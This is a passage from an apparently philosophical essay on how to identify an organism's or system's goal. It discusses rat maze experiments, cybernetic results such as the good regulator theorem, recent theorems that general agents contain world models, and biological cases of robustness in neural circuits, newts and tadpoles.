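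Kodaj justifies using one grain throughout by saying that the end and the activity leading up to it belong to the same level of reality. This blocks the trick, but it can also mean that the rat no longer counts as plastic. A rat that enters by the north door reaches the pellet facing south, and one that enters by the east door reaches it facing west. If we describe every stage by the position of the rat's body, four starting points lead to four different ends. To get a single end, we have to ignore which way the rat is facing but still distinguish which door it used. A general target always leaves out details of this kind, so we need a reason for leaving out some and not others.

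The rat's own behaviour can show which starting points and end states count as different. Two starting points are different if the movements that work from one would fail from the other. Moving a molecule doesn't change which movements work, but starting the rat from another door does. Two end states are the same if the rat settles for either. If we turn it round while it is eating, it carries on eating, so the direction it faces is not part of the target. If we drag it a foot away from the pellet, it goes back. Russell's first mark of goal-directed activity, that action stops when the organism reaches the goal, helps here because we can see from it what the organism will accept.

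This does not define the target exactly. A starving rat may eat a mouldy pellet that a well-fed one leaves alone, and some things will be borderline even for the same rat on the same day. But an inexact target can still be clearly more general than "this pellet" and clearly less general than "anything the rat could swallow".

### Behaviour that fits several goals

A hundred successful runs with the pellet at the centre would fit all five candidates equally well. Okasha thinks the basic problem with the systems view is that a process's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, a mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want it now or be willing to wait. It may want only the protein, or only to stop being hungry. If we define a goal by a list of statements that must be true when the mouse succeeds, we can always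 add another statement and get a narrower goal.

Okasha allows that considering what the system would do in other circumstances may help, but he would rather look inside it. Tugby describes a more hopeful approach, in which systems theorists test a suspected goal by changing the situation, which they can often do while knowing little about the system's parts. The following test designs would distinguish between our candidate goals.

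| What the experimenter does | One possible goal | Another possible goal |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the food to a side arm | The centre: the rat keeps going to the centre | Food: it goes to the side arm |
| Puts a new pellet at the centre and the old one further on | This pellet: it walks past the new one | Food: it eats the new one |
| Offers sweet pellets without calories next to plain pellets with calories | A sweet taste: it keeps choosing the sweet ones | Calories: it comes to choose the plain ones |
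| Puts calories directly into the rat's stomach | Eating: it still looks for the pellet | Calories: it stops looking when it has had enough |
| Offers rich food that shortens the rat's life | Food: it eats | Survival: it refuses, if it knows what the food does |

The table omits one candidate, a fixed series of movements such as ten steps forward and a left turn. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts how Sommerhoff ruled this out. He observed that if you flood a maze that a rat has mastered and drop the rat at the entry, it will swim to the food box. He concluded that when psychologists list an animal's responses, they are listing goals, not movements. Adams and Dickinson's experiments show that a description of the target can also be too broad. Their rats' pressing depended on whether they had an aversion to the particular food they had worked for, so they were not pressing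 for food in general.

The results would be ambiguous, because a rat that runs to the empty centre may still want food and expect to find it there. The experimenter can repeat the trial until the rat has had every chance to learn where the food is, but the rat's preferences can change during those weeks as well as its expectations. If it starts with the sweet pellets and ends up choosing the plain ones, it may have wanted calories all along and had to learn which pellets contained them, or it may have wanted something sweet and gradually gone off the taste. A new rat would not help much, since it would have to go through the same training.

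The survival test is even less informative. A rat that eats the rich food may want to survive but not know that the food is bad for it. If rats can't learn that kind of fact, what they do with the food isn't evidence for or against survival as their goal.

### A rat with a sweet tooth

The main accounts differ on what the goal is, as the third test in the table shows. Suppose healthy rats keep choosing the sweet pellets for weeks and lose weight, although the plain ones are within reach.

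On the systems view, the goal is something sweet, because the rat follows the sweet pellets when the experimenter moves them but does nothing to make up for the missing calories. Wright's conditions give the same answer, provided the rat would stop choosing these pellets if they lost their taste. Bedau objects that this way of identifying goals assigns the wrong goal to a defective system, because such a system is plastic and persistent about the wrong state. A thermostat that reads five degrees too high would have the goal of keeping the room at 15°C when someone has set it to 20°C.

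If goals depend on inner representations, the answer depends on what the rat's inner state stands for. If it stands for nourishing food, the rat has mistaken sweetness for nourishment, and if it stands for the taste, the rat has got what it wanted. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They take this to show that a goal need not be completely encoded inside the agent. But it matters what the mouse would do with a yellow sponge. If it sniffed the sponge and kept searching, something in the mouse distinguished cheese from other yellow things, even if the mouse was unaware of it. If it was satisfied with the sponge, I see little reason to say it was after cheese.

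Selection suggests that the rat's goal is calories rather than sweetness. Rats that liked sweet things presumably left more offspring because those things usually contained calories. Self-maintenance also suggests calories, since the rat's body depends on them and not on sweetness. But neither account clearly makes calories the goal rather than survival or reproduction, since calories helped the rat's ancestors survive and surviving helped them reproduce. Okasha thinks that picking out one effect in such a chain as the goal is probably partly a matter of convention, as it is with functions.

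Predictive fit doesn't single out one goal either. Sweetness better predicts which pellet the rat will take next, but calories better predict which tastes rats will evolve. MacDermott and colleagues' score can also be higher for a narrower goal than the one the rat has, as it was for the rat that always used the same door.

I think we should say that these rats want something sweet and that their taste for it evolved as a way of getting calories. This treats them like the plankton that respond to light but benefit in some other way. The case differs from that of an immune system that attacks the body's own cells, which we can still say has the goal of destroying infections. Healthy immune systems distinguish microbes from the body's cells, so we can tell from them what the diseased one is failing to do. Even healthy rats in this example do not distinguish sweetness from calories, so we have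 no similar failure to point to.

### Goals of larger and smaller systems

Another way to keep several goals without contradiction is to assign them to different systems. In an example Tugby reports from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a bird that eats insects contributes to its own survival, and arguably to that of its species and its genes, or to a stable population of insects. Tugby argues that the goals still do not depend on our point of view, because the nature of each system determines its goal.

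This works well when we can identify the system without mentioning its goal, as we can with the bird. It works less well for the kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in the blood, which we usually treat as one system because they both regulate it. On Tugby's reading of Nagel, a system's goal is part of what makes it the system it is, so we can't always identify the system before looking for its goal.

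Garson uses the same example to reject the complaint that the systems view makes the choice of goal arbitrary. He says the definition of a goal and some basic physiology together imply that keeping the blood at about 90 per cent water is a goal. He is right that nobody could stipulate 80 per cent instead, because the body would work against it. But the body also restores whatever depends on the 90 per cent level, such as easy blood flow. Physiology determines the level, but not whether the goal is the level itself or its benefit, and Garson himself accepts that a system may have several goals.

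### Many utility functions, one best policy

The same problem arises when we describe a goal by a utility function. Suppose a rat can be in one of two states, in its nest or at the centre of the maze. At the start of each minute, it stays where it is or moves to the other place. After each minute, there is a one-in-ten chance that the session ends, so on average ten minutes remain. Let *g* be the utility of a minute at the centre, let a minute in the nest be worth nothing, and let *c* be the cost of a move. If the rat goes to the centre and stays there, its expected utility is

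10*g* − *c*

and if it stays in the nest, its expected utility is zero. As long as *g* is positive and *c* is at least zero but less than 10*g*, the best policy is to leave the nest at once and then stay at the centre. Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this. The last column of the table shows what happens if the chance of ending rises to one in two, so that on average only two minutes remain.

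| Utility of a minute at the centre (*g*) | Cost of a move (*c*) | Expected gain from going, ten minutes left | Expected gain from going, two minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | −12 |

With ten minutes left, all three rats would behave identically, although the first doesn't mind effort and the others strongly dislike it. A shorter session would distinguish the first rat from the others, because it would still go and they would stay at home. The last two rats would make the same choice in every possible session, since doubling every utility never changes which option is best. This probably doesn't matter, because two utility functions that rank every option the same way, including gambles, may not describe different goals.

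The choice of states matters more, because it determines which goals the calculation can distinguish. In this model the food is always at the centre, so *g* could be the value of food, of calories or of being at the centre. To tell these apart, we would need at least a third state, in which the food is somewhere else.

### What could settle the question

When candidate goals can be separated, an experimenter can often rule out most of them by testing them one at a time. If the rat follows the food to the side arm, accepts several kinds of pellets and refuses a lead weight, we can say it is after food, or at least certain kinds of food. That level of generality is based on the substitutions the rat accepts, so we are not imposing it.

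Some questions would remain even if we knew everything the rat would ever do. If two outcomes are really the same, no experimenter can offer one without the other. For example, an astronaut might travel to the Evening Star without realising that it is Venus, a case Rajcic and Søgaard also use. She can still show us how she thinks of her destination, for instance by continuing to pack after someone tells her that Venus is too hot to land on. A rat gives us no comparable evidence, and there may be nothing further to find out about how it thinks of its pellet.

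The harder case is a rat that wants food and believes, whatever happens, that the food is at the centre of the maze. It would keep going to the centre for the rest of its life, just as a rat that wanted to be at the centre for its own sake would. We might reject the first description because such a belief is implausible, but we could not refute it by watching the rat run the maze. To tell the two rats apart, we would need to find out whether anything inside the rat represents the food separately from the place.

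## What flexible pursuit of a goal requires inside a system

Even when a rat's behaviour leaves its goal uncertain, we may be able to infer something about what is inside it from its success. Nerves, chemicals and thermostats can all reach a target by varying means, so no particular mechanism is necessary. But a heater that received no information about the temperature, directly or indirectly, could not keep a draughty room at 20°C through changing weather, whatever it was made of. Cyberneticians and AI researchers have tried to prove more ambitious results. The boldest claim is that any system that succeeds widely enough must contain a model of its surroundings.

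### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The English psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated the simplest of these results in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose the temperature outside can take nine values, and a heater has three settings that warm the room by 0, 5 or 10 degrees. The outside temperature is the disturbance, the heater's setting is the response, and the room's temperature is the outcome.

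| Outside (°C) | Room, heater off | Room, heater low | Room, heater high | Setting that keeps the outcomes to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −20 | −15 | −10 | High |
| −15 | −15 | −10 | −5 | Low |
| −10 | −10 | −5 | 0 | Off |
| −5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | High |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Low |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Off |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | High |
| 15 | 15 | 20 | 25 | Low |
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 30 | Off |

Each setting gives a different room temperature in each kind of weather. A given room temperature can therefore occur in at most three kinds of weather, one for each setting. With nine kinds of weather, no choice of settings can produce fewer than three room temperatures. The choices in the last column achieve this minimum, with −10, 5 and 20°C. The heater would need nine settings to hold the room at a single temperature.

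The heater needs enough settings, and it also has to pick the right one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives this as a second reading of the law: the available information limits how much appropriate selection a system can do. If the heater had nine settings but its thermometer distinguished only cold, mild and warm weather, with three outside temperatures in each group, there would again be at least three possible room temperatures.

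The law follows from counting, provided that no response works for two disturbances. A general target can easily break this condition. If any temperature above freezing will do, the heater can stay on high and succeed in six of the nine kinds of weather. The surroundings can also absorb some disturbances, as thick walls do. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet copes with many kinds of food and poison. The law therefore doesn't imply that a system needs a separate response for everything that might happen to it.

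### Ultrastability

Ashby had already considered how a system could acquire the right responses. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he described what he called ultrastability. An organism has essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for the organism to survive. Ordinary feedback keeps them there most of the time. When one of them goes outside its limits, a second process changes the parameters of that feedback, more or less blindly, and stops when the variable is back within them.

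Suppose someone crosses the wires of a machine that can heat or cool a room, so that the signal for heating now cools it. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, an ultrastable one would start changing its own connections once the room was too cold, and keep whichever arrangement brought the temperature back into range.

This can be very slow. With 20 two-way switches and only one combination that works, a system that tried combinations at random would need about a million attempts on average. If it could tell separately whether each switch was right, it would need about 40. Until the system finds the right combination, the essential variable stays outside its limits, which an animal might not survive.

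Ultrastability is one way to recover a target, though not necessarily the only one. Ashby's argument does show that a system can adapt to a change it had no way of predicting. The thermostat contains no description of the machine's wiring, but once it has settled, an engineer who opened it could work out from its connections that someone had crossed the wires. A system can therefore contain information about its surroundings without ever having explicitly represented them.

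### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, started from Sommerhoff's scheme and used the example of a hunter firing at a pheasant. The disturbance, Sommerhoff's coenetic variable, includes the bird's angle of flight, the wind and the light. The system *S* is the bird and the gun, and the regulator *R* is the relevant part of the hunter's brain. Together, *S* and *R* determine the outcome *Z*. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible:

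*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, whether or not that outcome is good. For example, a hunter who missed every bird in exactly the same way would get a perfect score.

Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way, so its response is a function of that state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

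1. A best regulator never responds to one state in ways that lead to different outcomes. Suppose a room is warm on 50 per cent of days and hot on 30 per cent, and on the other 20 per cent the heater chooses between the two at random. Overall the room is warm 60 per cent of the time, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the heater always chose "warm" on those days, the figure would be 70 per cent and the entropy 0.88 bits. The random heater was therefore not a best regulator.
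2. If a best regulator still uses several responses in one state, they must all lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them and do just as well.

The proof shows that a best regulator need not choose at random. Conant and Ashby called the function *h* a model because it matches each state of the system with a response. They conceded that some equally good regulators are not models even in this sense, but called them unnecessarily complex. They still concluded that model-making is compulsory, and that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* likewise requires the regulator to "be (contain)" a model.

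Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, reply that it takes some imagination to draw this lesson from the theorem, because the function from states to responses could be trivial. For example, if a cellar stays at 12°C in all weather unless someone heats it, a heater that is permanently off is an optimal regulator there. Its function assigns "off" to every kind of weather, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the heater is a model of the weather. The criticism seems decisive against the strong reading, because the theorem describes how responses depend on states and doesn't constrain what produces the responses.

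### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby thought correcting errors was a primitive way to regulate, because the error has to happen first. A cow's brain makes the body generate heat when the cow's blood cools. But when an experimenter drives ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has already detected the cold. The internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, applies to controllers that have to rely on the error.

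Suppose such a controller eventually removes the error completely for every disturbance of a certain kind, and still does so if the properties of the controlled system change slightly. The principle is that the controller must then contain a process that could itself generate disturbances of that kind. For a constant disturbance, such as steady cold weather, a suitable controller is

*o*(*t* + 1) = *o*(*t*) + *c*(*r* − *p*(*t*))

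Here *o* is the warming in degrees, *r* the target temperature, *p* the thermometer reading and *c* how strongly the controller reacts. With *r* = 20, *c* = 0.5 and an outside temperature of 0°C, a room that starts at 0°C warms to 10, 15 and then 17.5°C, and continues to approach 20°C. If the outside temperature then drops to −10°C, the warming rises from 20 to 30 degrees.

Unlike Powers's heater, this controller can produce heat when there is no gap, because when *p* equals *r* the equation reduces to *o*(*t* + 1) = *o*(*t*). Constant weather obeys the same equation, and in this sense the controller contains a model of the weather. If the outside temperature rose and fell every day, the controller would always lag a little behind. To cancel that disturbance exactly, it would need a part that could oscillate with a 24-hour period.

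This constrains what goes on inside the controller, though a circuit or a tank of water could satisfy it. But it applies only to perfect regulation. Powers's heater has no internal model and leaves the room 0.4 degrees too cold in freezing weather, which few people would notice. The model also contains very little. It describes the disturbance rather than the room, and when the disturbance is constant, it is only the ability to hold a value.

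### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a result that covers every good regulator by changing what "model" means. They consider an agent and an environment that are both deterministic and change in discrete steps. An observer chooses which combined states of the two are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is some group of acceptable combined states that the pair never leaves once inside it.

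Suppose a room warms by 1°C each minute when the heater is on and cools by 1°C each minute when it is off. The thermostat switches off when the room reaches 21°C and on when it falls to 19°C. If the room starts at 19°C with the thermostat on, the temperature cycles through 20, 21, 20 and 19°C. The room is therefore at 19 or 20°C whenever the thermostat is on and at 20 or 21°C whenever it is off.

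We can interpret the "on" state as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20°C. After heating the room for a minute, a reasoner with this belief would expect it to be at 20 or 21°C. If the sensor then signalled 21°C, the thermostat would switch off, and its new belief, 20 or 21°C, would fit the evidence. If there was no signal, the room would be at 20°C, and the old belief would still fit. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details in this way, as long as it never rules out the true state.

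The proof generalises the example. For each inner state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can accompany it in the group the pair never leaves. The lists behave like consistent beliefs exactly when the pair never leaves the group. The agent also "believes" at every moment that its goal is satisfied, because every combined state in the group is acceptable.

The theorem applies equally to a doorstop, which has only one inner state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial, unlike a detective's beliefs, which change with each clue. They say the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

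Because the theorem is an equivalence, being interpretable in this way is another description of successful regulation, not a further requirement. It would be more informative to prove when the beliefs have to be non-trivial, but Virgo and colleagues leave that for later work. They also say it is not obvious how to extend the result to systems that involve chance.

### One goal in many environments

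Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must have learned if it can pursue one goal in many altered environments. Kenton and colleagues gave their mouse time to learn about the ice before they tested it, but Richens and Everitt's agent is told what has changed and must choose well at once, without practice.

Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet, and it wins if it is right. We want to know the probability *x* that turning on the sprinkler makes the lawn wet. We tell the agent that we will turn on the sprinkler with probability *q*, and otherwise dry the lawn completely. It cannot see which we did. The chance that the lawn is wet is *qx*, so the agent should bet on "wet" when *qx* is more than one half. If it switches from "dry" to "wet" at *q* = 0.625, then *x* = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

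The general proof works the same way, by mixing interventions in different proportions and finding where the best decision changes. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of the kind they consider, an optimal agent's decisions determine all the causal relations among the variables that affect its success, and their probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. The result excludes some finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the payoffs vary but not their average. Such a variable never affects the best decision, so it can't be inferred from the agent's decisions.

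The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it cannot observe. Its decision must also have no effect on the parts of the environment that matter to its success. This second assumption fits someone betting on a lawn, but not a rat whose steps change its location. Richens and Everitt adopted it mainly to simplify the proofs and expect that they could remove it.

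They say that the agent must have "learned" a causal model, but they prove only that its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one. We could recover the number 0.8 from an agent that had only memorised a list of when to bet on "wet", even if no part of the agent stood for the sprinkler.

### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. For each goal with up to *n* stages, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

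We can replace the mouse on the ice with a robot that takes instructions. When it chooses right, it moves right with probability 0.75. We ask it to press a red or a blue button and then choose right 20 times from the middle square. If it presses red, it succeeds by moving right at most *r* times, and if it presses blue, by moving right more than *r* times. At *r* = 14, blue is the better choice, with a 62 per cent chance of success. At *r* = 15, red is better, with 59 per cent. A perfect robot therefore switches from blue to red at 15, and dividing 15 by 20 gives us the probability, 0.75.

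In general, if *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, we can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *P* = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 for goals of up to 101 stages and 0.0065 for goals of up to 10,001. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only pursues goals it must achieve in a single step, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

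An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell at about the rate the theorem suggests as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a world model, but they note that they have proved only that the policy encodes such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Another reason for caution is that the goals in the proof are close to being questions. Asking the robot to bet on more or fewer than 15 successes indirectly asks how slippery the ice is. A salmon that finds its native stream by many routes has only one target, and nobody can give it instructions of this kind. The theorem therefore applies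 to systems that can take on many goals, which is a different ability from reaching one goal by many means.

### Replies from 2026

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. This version requires the agent to have at least slightly more than half the best possible chance of success. An agent that always chose between red and blue by tossing a coin would reach half, but an observer could learn nothing from its choices.

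Cifuentes points out that, oddly, this extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After the first choice, the agent can wander at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually complete the required attempts. It only has to judge correctly which of the two results is more likely, and it may succeed without ever knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes also suggests that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less, which supports the suspicion that the result depends heavily on the goals used in the proof.

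Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes good performance only on average over a set of tests, and draws conclusions that are more directly about the agent's internals. Suppose two corridors lead a rat to the same junction equally often. The food is behind the left door 80 per cent of the time if the rat came by the west corridor and 20 per cent if it came by the east, and otherwise it is behind the right door. A rat that remembers which way it came can succeed 80 per cent of the time. One that doesn't will succeed 50 per cent of the time however it chooses, which is 37.5 per cent less often.

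Nayebi's theorem puts a lower limit on this loss for any agent whose memory merges histories that call for opposite, confident choices. A sufficiently successful rat must therefore be in different inner states after the two corridors. The difference could be a pattern of activity in its brain or just the way it leans. Nayebi also proves that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests, and keep no unnecessary distinctions, must sort the relevant histories in the same way in their memories. This holds however differently the two are built, so it limits what can vary in multiple realisation without ruling it out.

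A system needs only as much internal structure as its tests require. A rat that always came by the west corridor would not need to remember anything. Simple bets also don't reveal exact probabilities, since always choosing the left door would be right whether the food was there 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

### Structure, information or behaviour

Whether a successful system "contains a model" depends partly on how strictly we define "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions that people use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. In that sense, the theorems by Richens and his co-authors show that their agents contain models. But the theorems recover the model only from the policy, so they constrain the relation between input and output and show how much information about the world that relation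 carries.

An enormous list of what to do in every situation would satisfy the theorems. With 20 states and 5 actions, there could be 10²⁰ ten-step histories to list for each goal, so no rat or robot is likely to work that way. A system with limited memory has to store the information more compactly, and a reusable description of its surroundings is one good way to do that. This is a sensible reason to expect models inside capable systems, but it depends on memory limits that are not part of the theorems.

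The internal model principle and Nayebi's result about memory do constrain a system's internals. The first requires a particular kind of dynamics for perfect regulation, and the second requires different inner states where the right choice depends on the past. Neither requires a goal representation. The integrating controller does have a target temperature, but we put it there by writing *r* into the equation.

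None of these theorems would help us distinguish a rat that is convinced its food is always at the centre of the maze from one that just wants to be there, because the theorems all start from a system's behaviour, and the two rats behave the same way.

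## Experiments in which the means change and the outcome stays

Two rats that behave alike in every maze may still differ inside, and the only way to find out is to examine their insides or disable a part. Biologists have done such experiments on muscles, nerves, genes and whole heads, and in many cases the outcome hardly changed. That alone shows only that the system is robust, as a brick is if it survives a fall. To call the result route variation, mechanism substitution or multiple realisation, we also need to know what happened inside the system.

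### Two fingers on a scale

Someone who presses a doorbell ten times reaches it with a slightly different movement each time. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, explained this by arguing that the best controller corrects only deviations that interfere with the task.

Suppose a woman has to press on a kitchen scale with two fingers so that the total force is 10 newtons. Forces of (4, 6) and (7, 3) both succeed. Forces of (5, 7) add up to 12, so she has to reduce the total by 2 newtons, by easing off with either finger or both. If she splits the correction equally, she ends up at (4, 6). A stricter controller that aimed for 5 newtons from each finger would correct all three pairs.

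Muscles respond to commands with random errors, which are larger for larger commands. The table is based on the assumptions that each adjustment has a random error with a standard deviation of a fifth of the adjustment's size, and that the two fingers' errors are independent.

| Forces | Total | Adjustments if only the total matters | Error added to the total | Adjustments if each finger must give 5 | Error added to the total |
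|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | 10 | None | 0 | +1, −1 | 0.28 |
| (7, 3) | 10 | None | 0 | −2, +2 | 0.57 |
| (5, 7) | 12 | −1, −1 | 0.28 | 0, −2 | 0.40 |

The stricter controller produces a less accurate total in every case. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), by the same two authors, claims more generally that under uncertainty the best strategy allows variability wherever it doesn't affect the task.

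This is route variation, since one unchanged controller produces all the successful pairs. An experimenter can also use such variation to find a general target. If the experimenter pushes the fingers to (7, 3) and they stay there, but a push to (5, 7) brings a correction, the target is apparently the total. There are two other explanations to rule out. A mechanical link can keep a total constant without any control, as when two buckets hang from a rope over a pulley and one rises as the other falls. Or the woman may be unable to feel that her fingers are pressing unequally. The experimenter can check this by asking her to keep the forces equal. If she then corrects (7, 3), she could probably feel the difference before and left it alone because it didn't matter for the task.

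The mechanism can stay the same even when a finger is disabled. Suppose the first finger is stuck at 2 newtons and the second is pressing with 4. The total is 4 newtons short of the target, so the controller commands each finger to add 2. Only the second finger responds, which gives (2, 6). The next corrections give (2, 7) and (2, 7.5), and the second finger approaches 8. The controller follows the same rule throughout, although an observer who saw only the fingers might conclude that a backup mechanism had taken over.

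### Maze rats with different muscles and senses

Early in the twentieth century, many psychologists thought a rat ran a maze by the feel of its own movements. Carr and Watson (1908) eliminated the rat's other senses, one or several at a time, and concluded that these bodily sensations were fundamental. They allowed that a rat might use other senses if it had to. When they shortened the alleys of a maze their rats had mastered, the rats ran into the walls.

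In 1930 D. A. Macfarlane ran a test similar to Sommerhoff's flooded maze, but in reverse. He trained rats to swim through a maze to food, then put in a floor so that they had to wade. They still took the right turns, with few mistakes. Like Sommerhoff's test, this rules out a fixed series of movements. But the rats may have used the same memory of the turns both times. In that case this was route variation, because the floor changed their movements but left whatever chose the turns intact. The experiment also doesn't show that the rats were after the food. That would take a test like Adams and Dickinson's, in which the food loses its value.

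In 1929, Karl Lashley and Josephine Ball cut spinal nerve tracts that they thought carried rats' sensations of movement. The rats still ran the maze. Hunter (1929) gave three reasons for caution about this result. The maze was a simple alternation of right and left turns, so a rat might manage with very little sensation. Some of the sensations might have travelled by other tracts. The rats might also have used cues from the maze and the room around it.

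Hunter meant the last point as an objection, but if the rats switched to outside cues after the operation, Lashley and Ball had produced a case of mechanism substitution. If the rats had been using those cues all along, the operation had only removed something they didn't need. To find out which happened, an experimenter would have to test whether rats that had not had the operation could still run the maze without the outside cues.

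### Similar rhythms from different circuits

In a small circuit of neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters, three types of cell fire in a repeating sequence. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of this circuit, varying the cells and the strengths of the connections between them. Many very different versions produced similar rhythms. This is multiple realisation, at least in simulated circuits, but not mechanism substitution, because no circuit lost one way of producing the rhythm and replaced it with another.

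How many firing patterns count as "the same" rhythm depends on how precisely the rhythm is defined. A 2026 simulation study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, defines ten orders of firing events that count as the right kind of rhythm, and its first collection of circuits included eight of them. A second collection also had to match the timing seen in real animals, and all of its circuits fired in the same order. These circuits still differed greatly inside, since seven of their 15 settings covered more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. A loose definition of the outcome therefore does not by itself explain the variety of mechanisms.

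*Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* examines a model of the crab's circuit with 31 settings. It describes a continuous path between two versions of the model with very different settings. The rhythm persists all along this path, although a small step off it can destroy the rhythm. A circuit's settings could therefore change greatly without altering what the circuit does, provided they changed together in the right way.

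Circuits that behave the same in ordinary conditions can behave differently under stress. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls these hidden differences "cryptic" and explains that a disturbance can expose them. For example, injecting current into neurons shifts the timing of the rhythm by an amount that depends on how the neurons connect. In a 2025 modelling study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, the rhythm tolerates changes in the connections between cells better than changes in the cells' own channels.

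Working versions can also be rare. *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior*, from 2026, uses a model of the neurons that help the worm *C. elegans* avoid harm. An earlier search had tried 15,647,317 combinations of settings, and 667 of them, about one in 23,000, gave adult worms both suitable behaviour and suitable physiology. When the researchers substituted the wiring of a dauer, a larval stage that can survive harsh conditions, only 193 combinations passed the same tests. Settings that had worked equally well in the adult therefore differed in how well they worked after the rewiring.

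None of this makes the rhythm a goal, because a circuit with fixed settings does nothing to restore its rhythm after someone disrupts those settings. Real neurons can compensate in a way, by adjusting their properties to keep their activity near a certain level. But that might not restore the rhythm, because every cell could fire at the right average rate while the cells fired in the wrong order.

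### Newts with oversized cells

Driesch's sea urchins formed a normal body from too few cells, and Gerhard Fankhauser's newts formed one from cells that were too big. Extra sets of chromosomes make a salamander's or newt's cells larger. *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* explains that Fankhauser found the animals stayed about the same size, with fewer cells that sometimes needed a different arrangement. *What determines cell size?* describes his example of a developing kidney tubule. In a newt with the usual two sets of chromosomes, five or six column-shaped cells encircle the tubule. In a newt with five sets, two flattened cells curve around it, and the tubule is about the same width.

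The tubules are a clear case of multiple realisation, because different animals have the same structure built from different arrangements of cells. It is harder to say whether a different process produced it. *What determines cell size?* infers that newts have some way of sensing the size of their cells and adjusting the cells' shape. *Recounting the history of polyploid research* offers a simpler explanation, based on Wolpert's theory that cells detect their positions from chemical gradients. If a gradient's length depends on how its molecules diffuse, a leg will be the same length whatever the size of its cells. The same mechanism could then produce both kinds of newt. This explains the size of a leg better than it does the tubule, since a gradient that marks a tubule's position doesn't bend two cells into a ring.

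Nematodes cannot adjust their cell number in this way, because their cells divide in a fixed sequence. In the wasp *Nasonia*, a strain that has carried extra chromosomes for many generations has fewer and larger wing cells. Its females have about 902 cells per wing with two sets of chromosomes and 710 with three, according to *Effects of polyploidization and their evolutionary implications*. A newly created strain showed no such reduction. Natural selection may therefore have produced the adjustment in these wasps over many generations, and a single embryo may be unable to make it.

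### Faces that recover and faces that don't

Tadpoles can often correct a misshapen face before they become frogs. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin reported that displaced jaws and other parts of the face returned towards their normal shapes and places, partly through movements that don't occur in a normalface. This is route variation, because the face develops towards its usual form by an unusual path.

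Later work found a limit to how well tadpoles correct facial defects. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) compared two drugs that deform the face. They measured the tadpoles when feeding began and again around the time the hind legs started to bud, with 24 to 30 animals per group for the cartilage measurements. After thioridazine, the shape of the eyes and the angle of the mouth returned to normal, and some muscles recovered although the cartilage beside them did not. After ivermectin, the defects mostly persisted or got worse, and the spread of one jaw cartilage worsened in every tadpole.

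Ivermectin initially did more damage in some places, but that can't fully explain the different outcomes. The angle of one cartilage, the ceratohyal, was similarly abnormal in both groups at first, then returned to normal after thioridazine and became more abnormal after ivermectin. Jones and colleagues suspect that nerves are involved, because the tadpoles that recovered had extra nerve branches and the others had too few. So far this is only a correlation, and the drugs may also have affected different cells.

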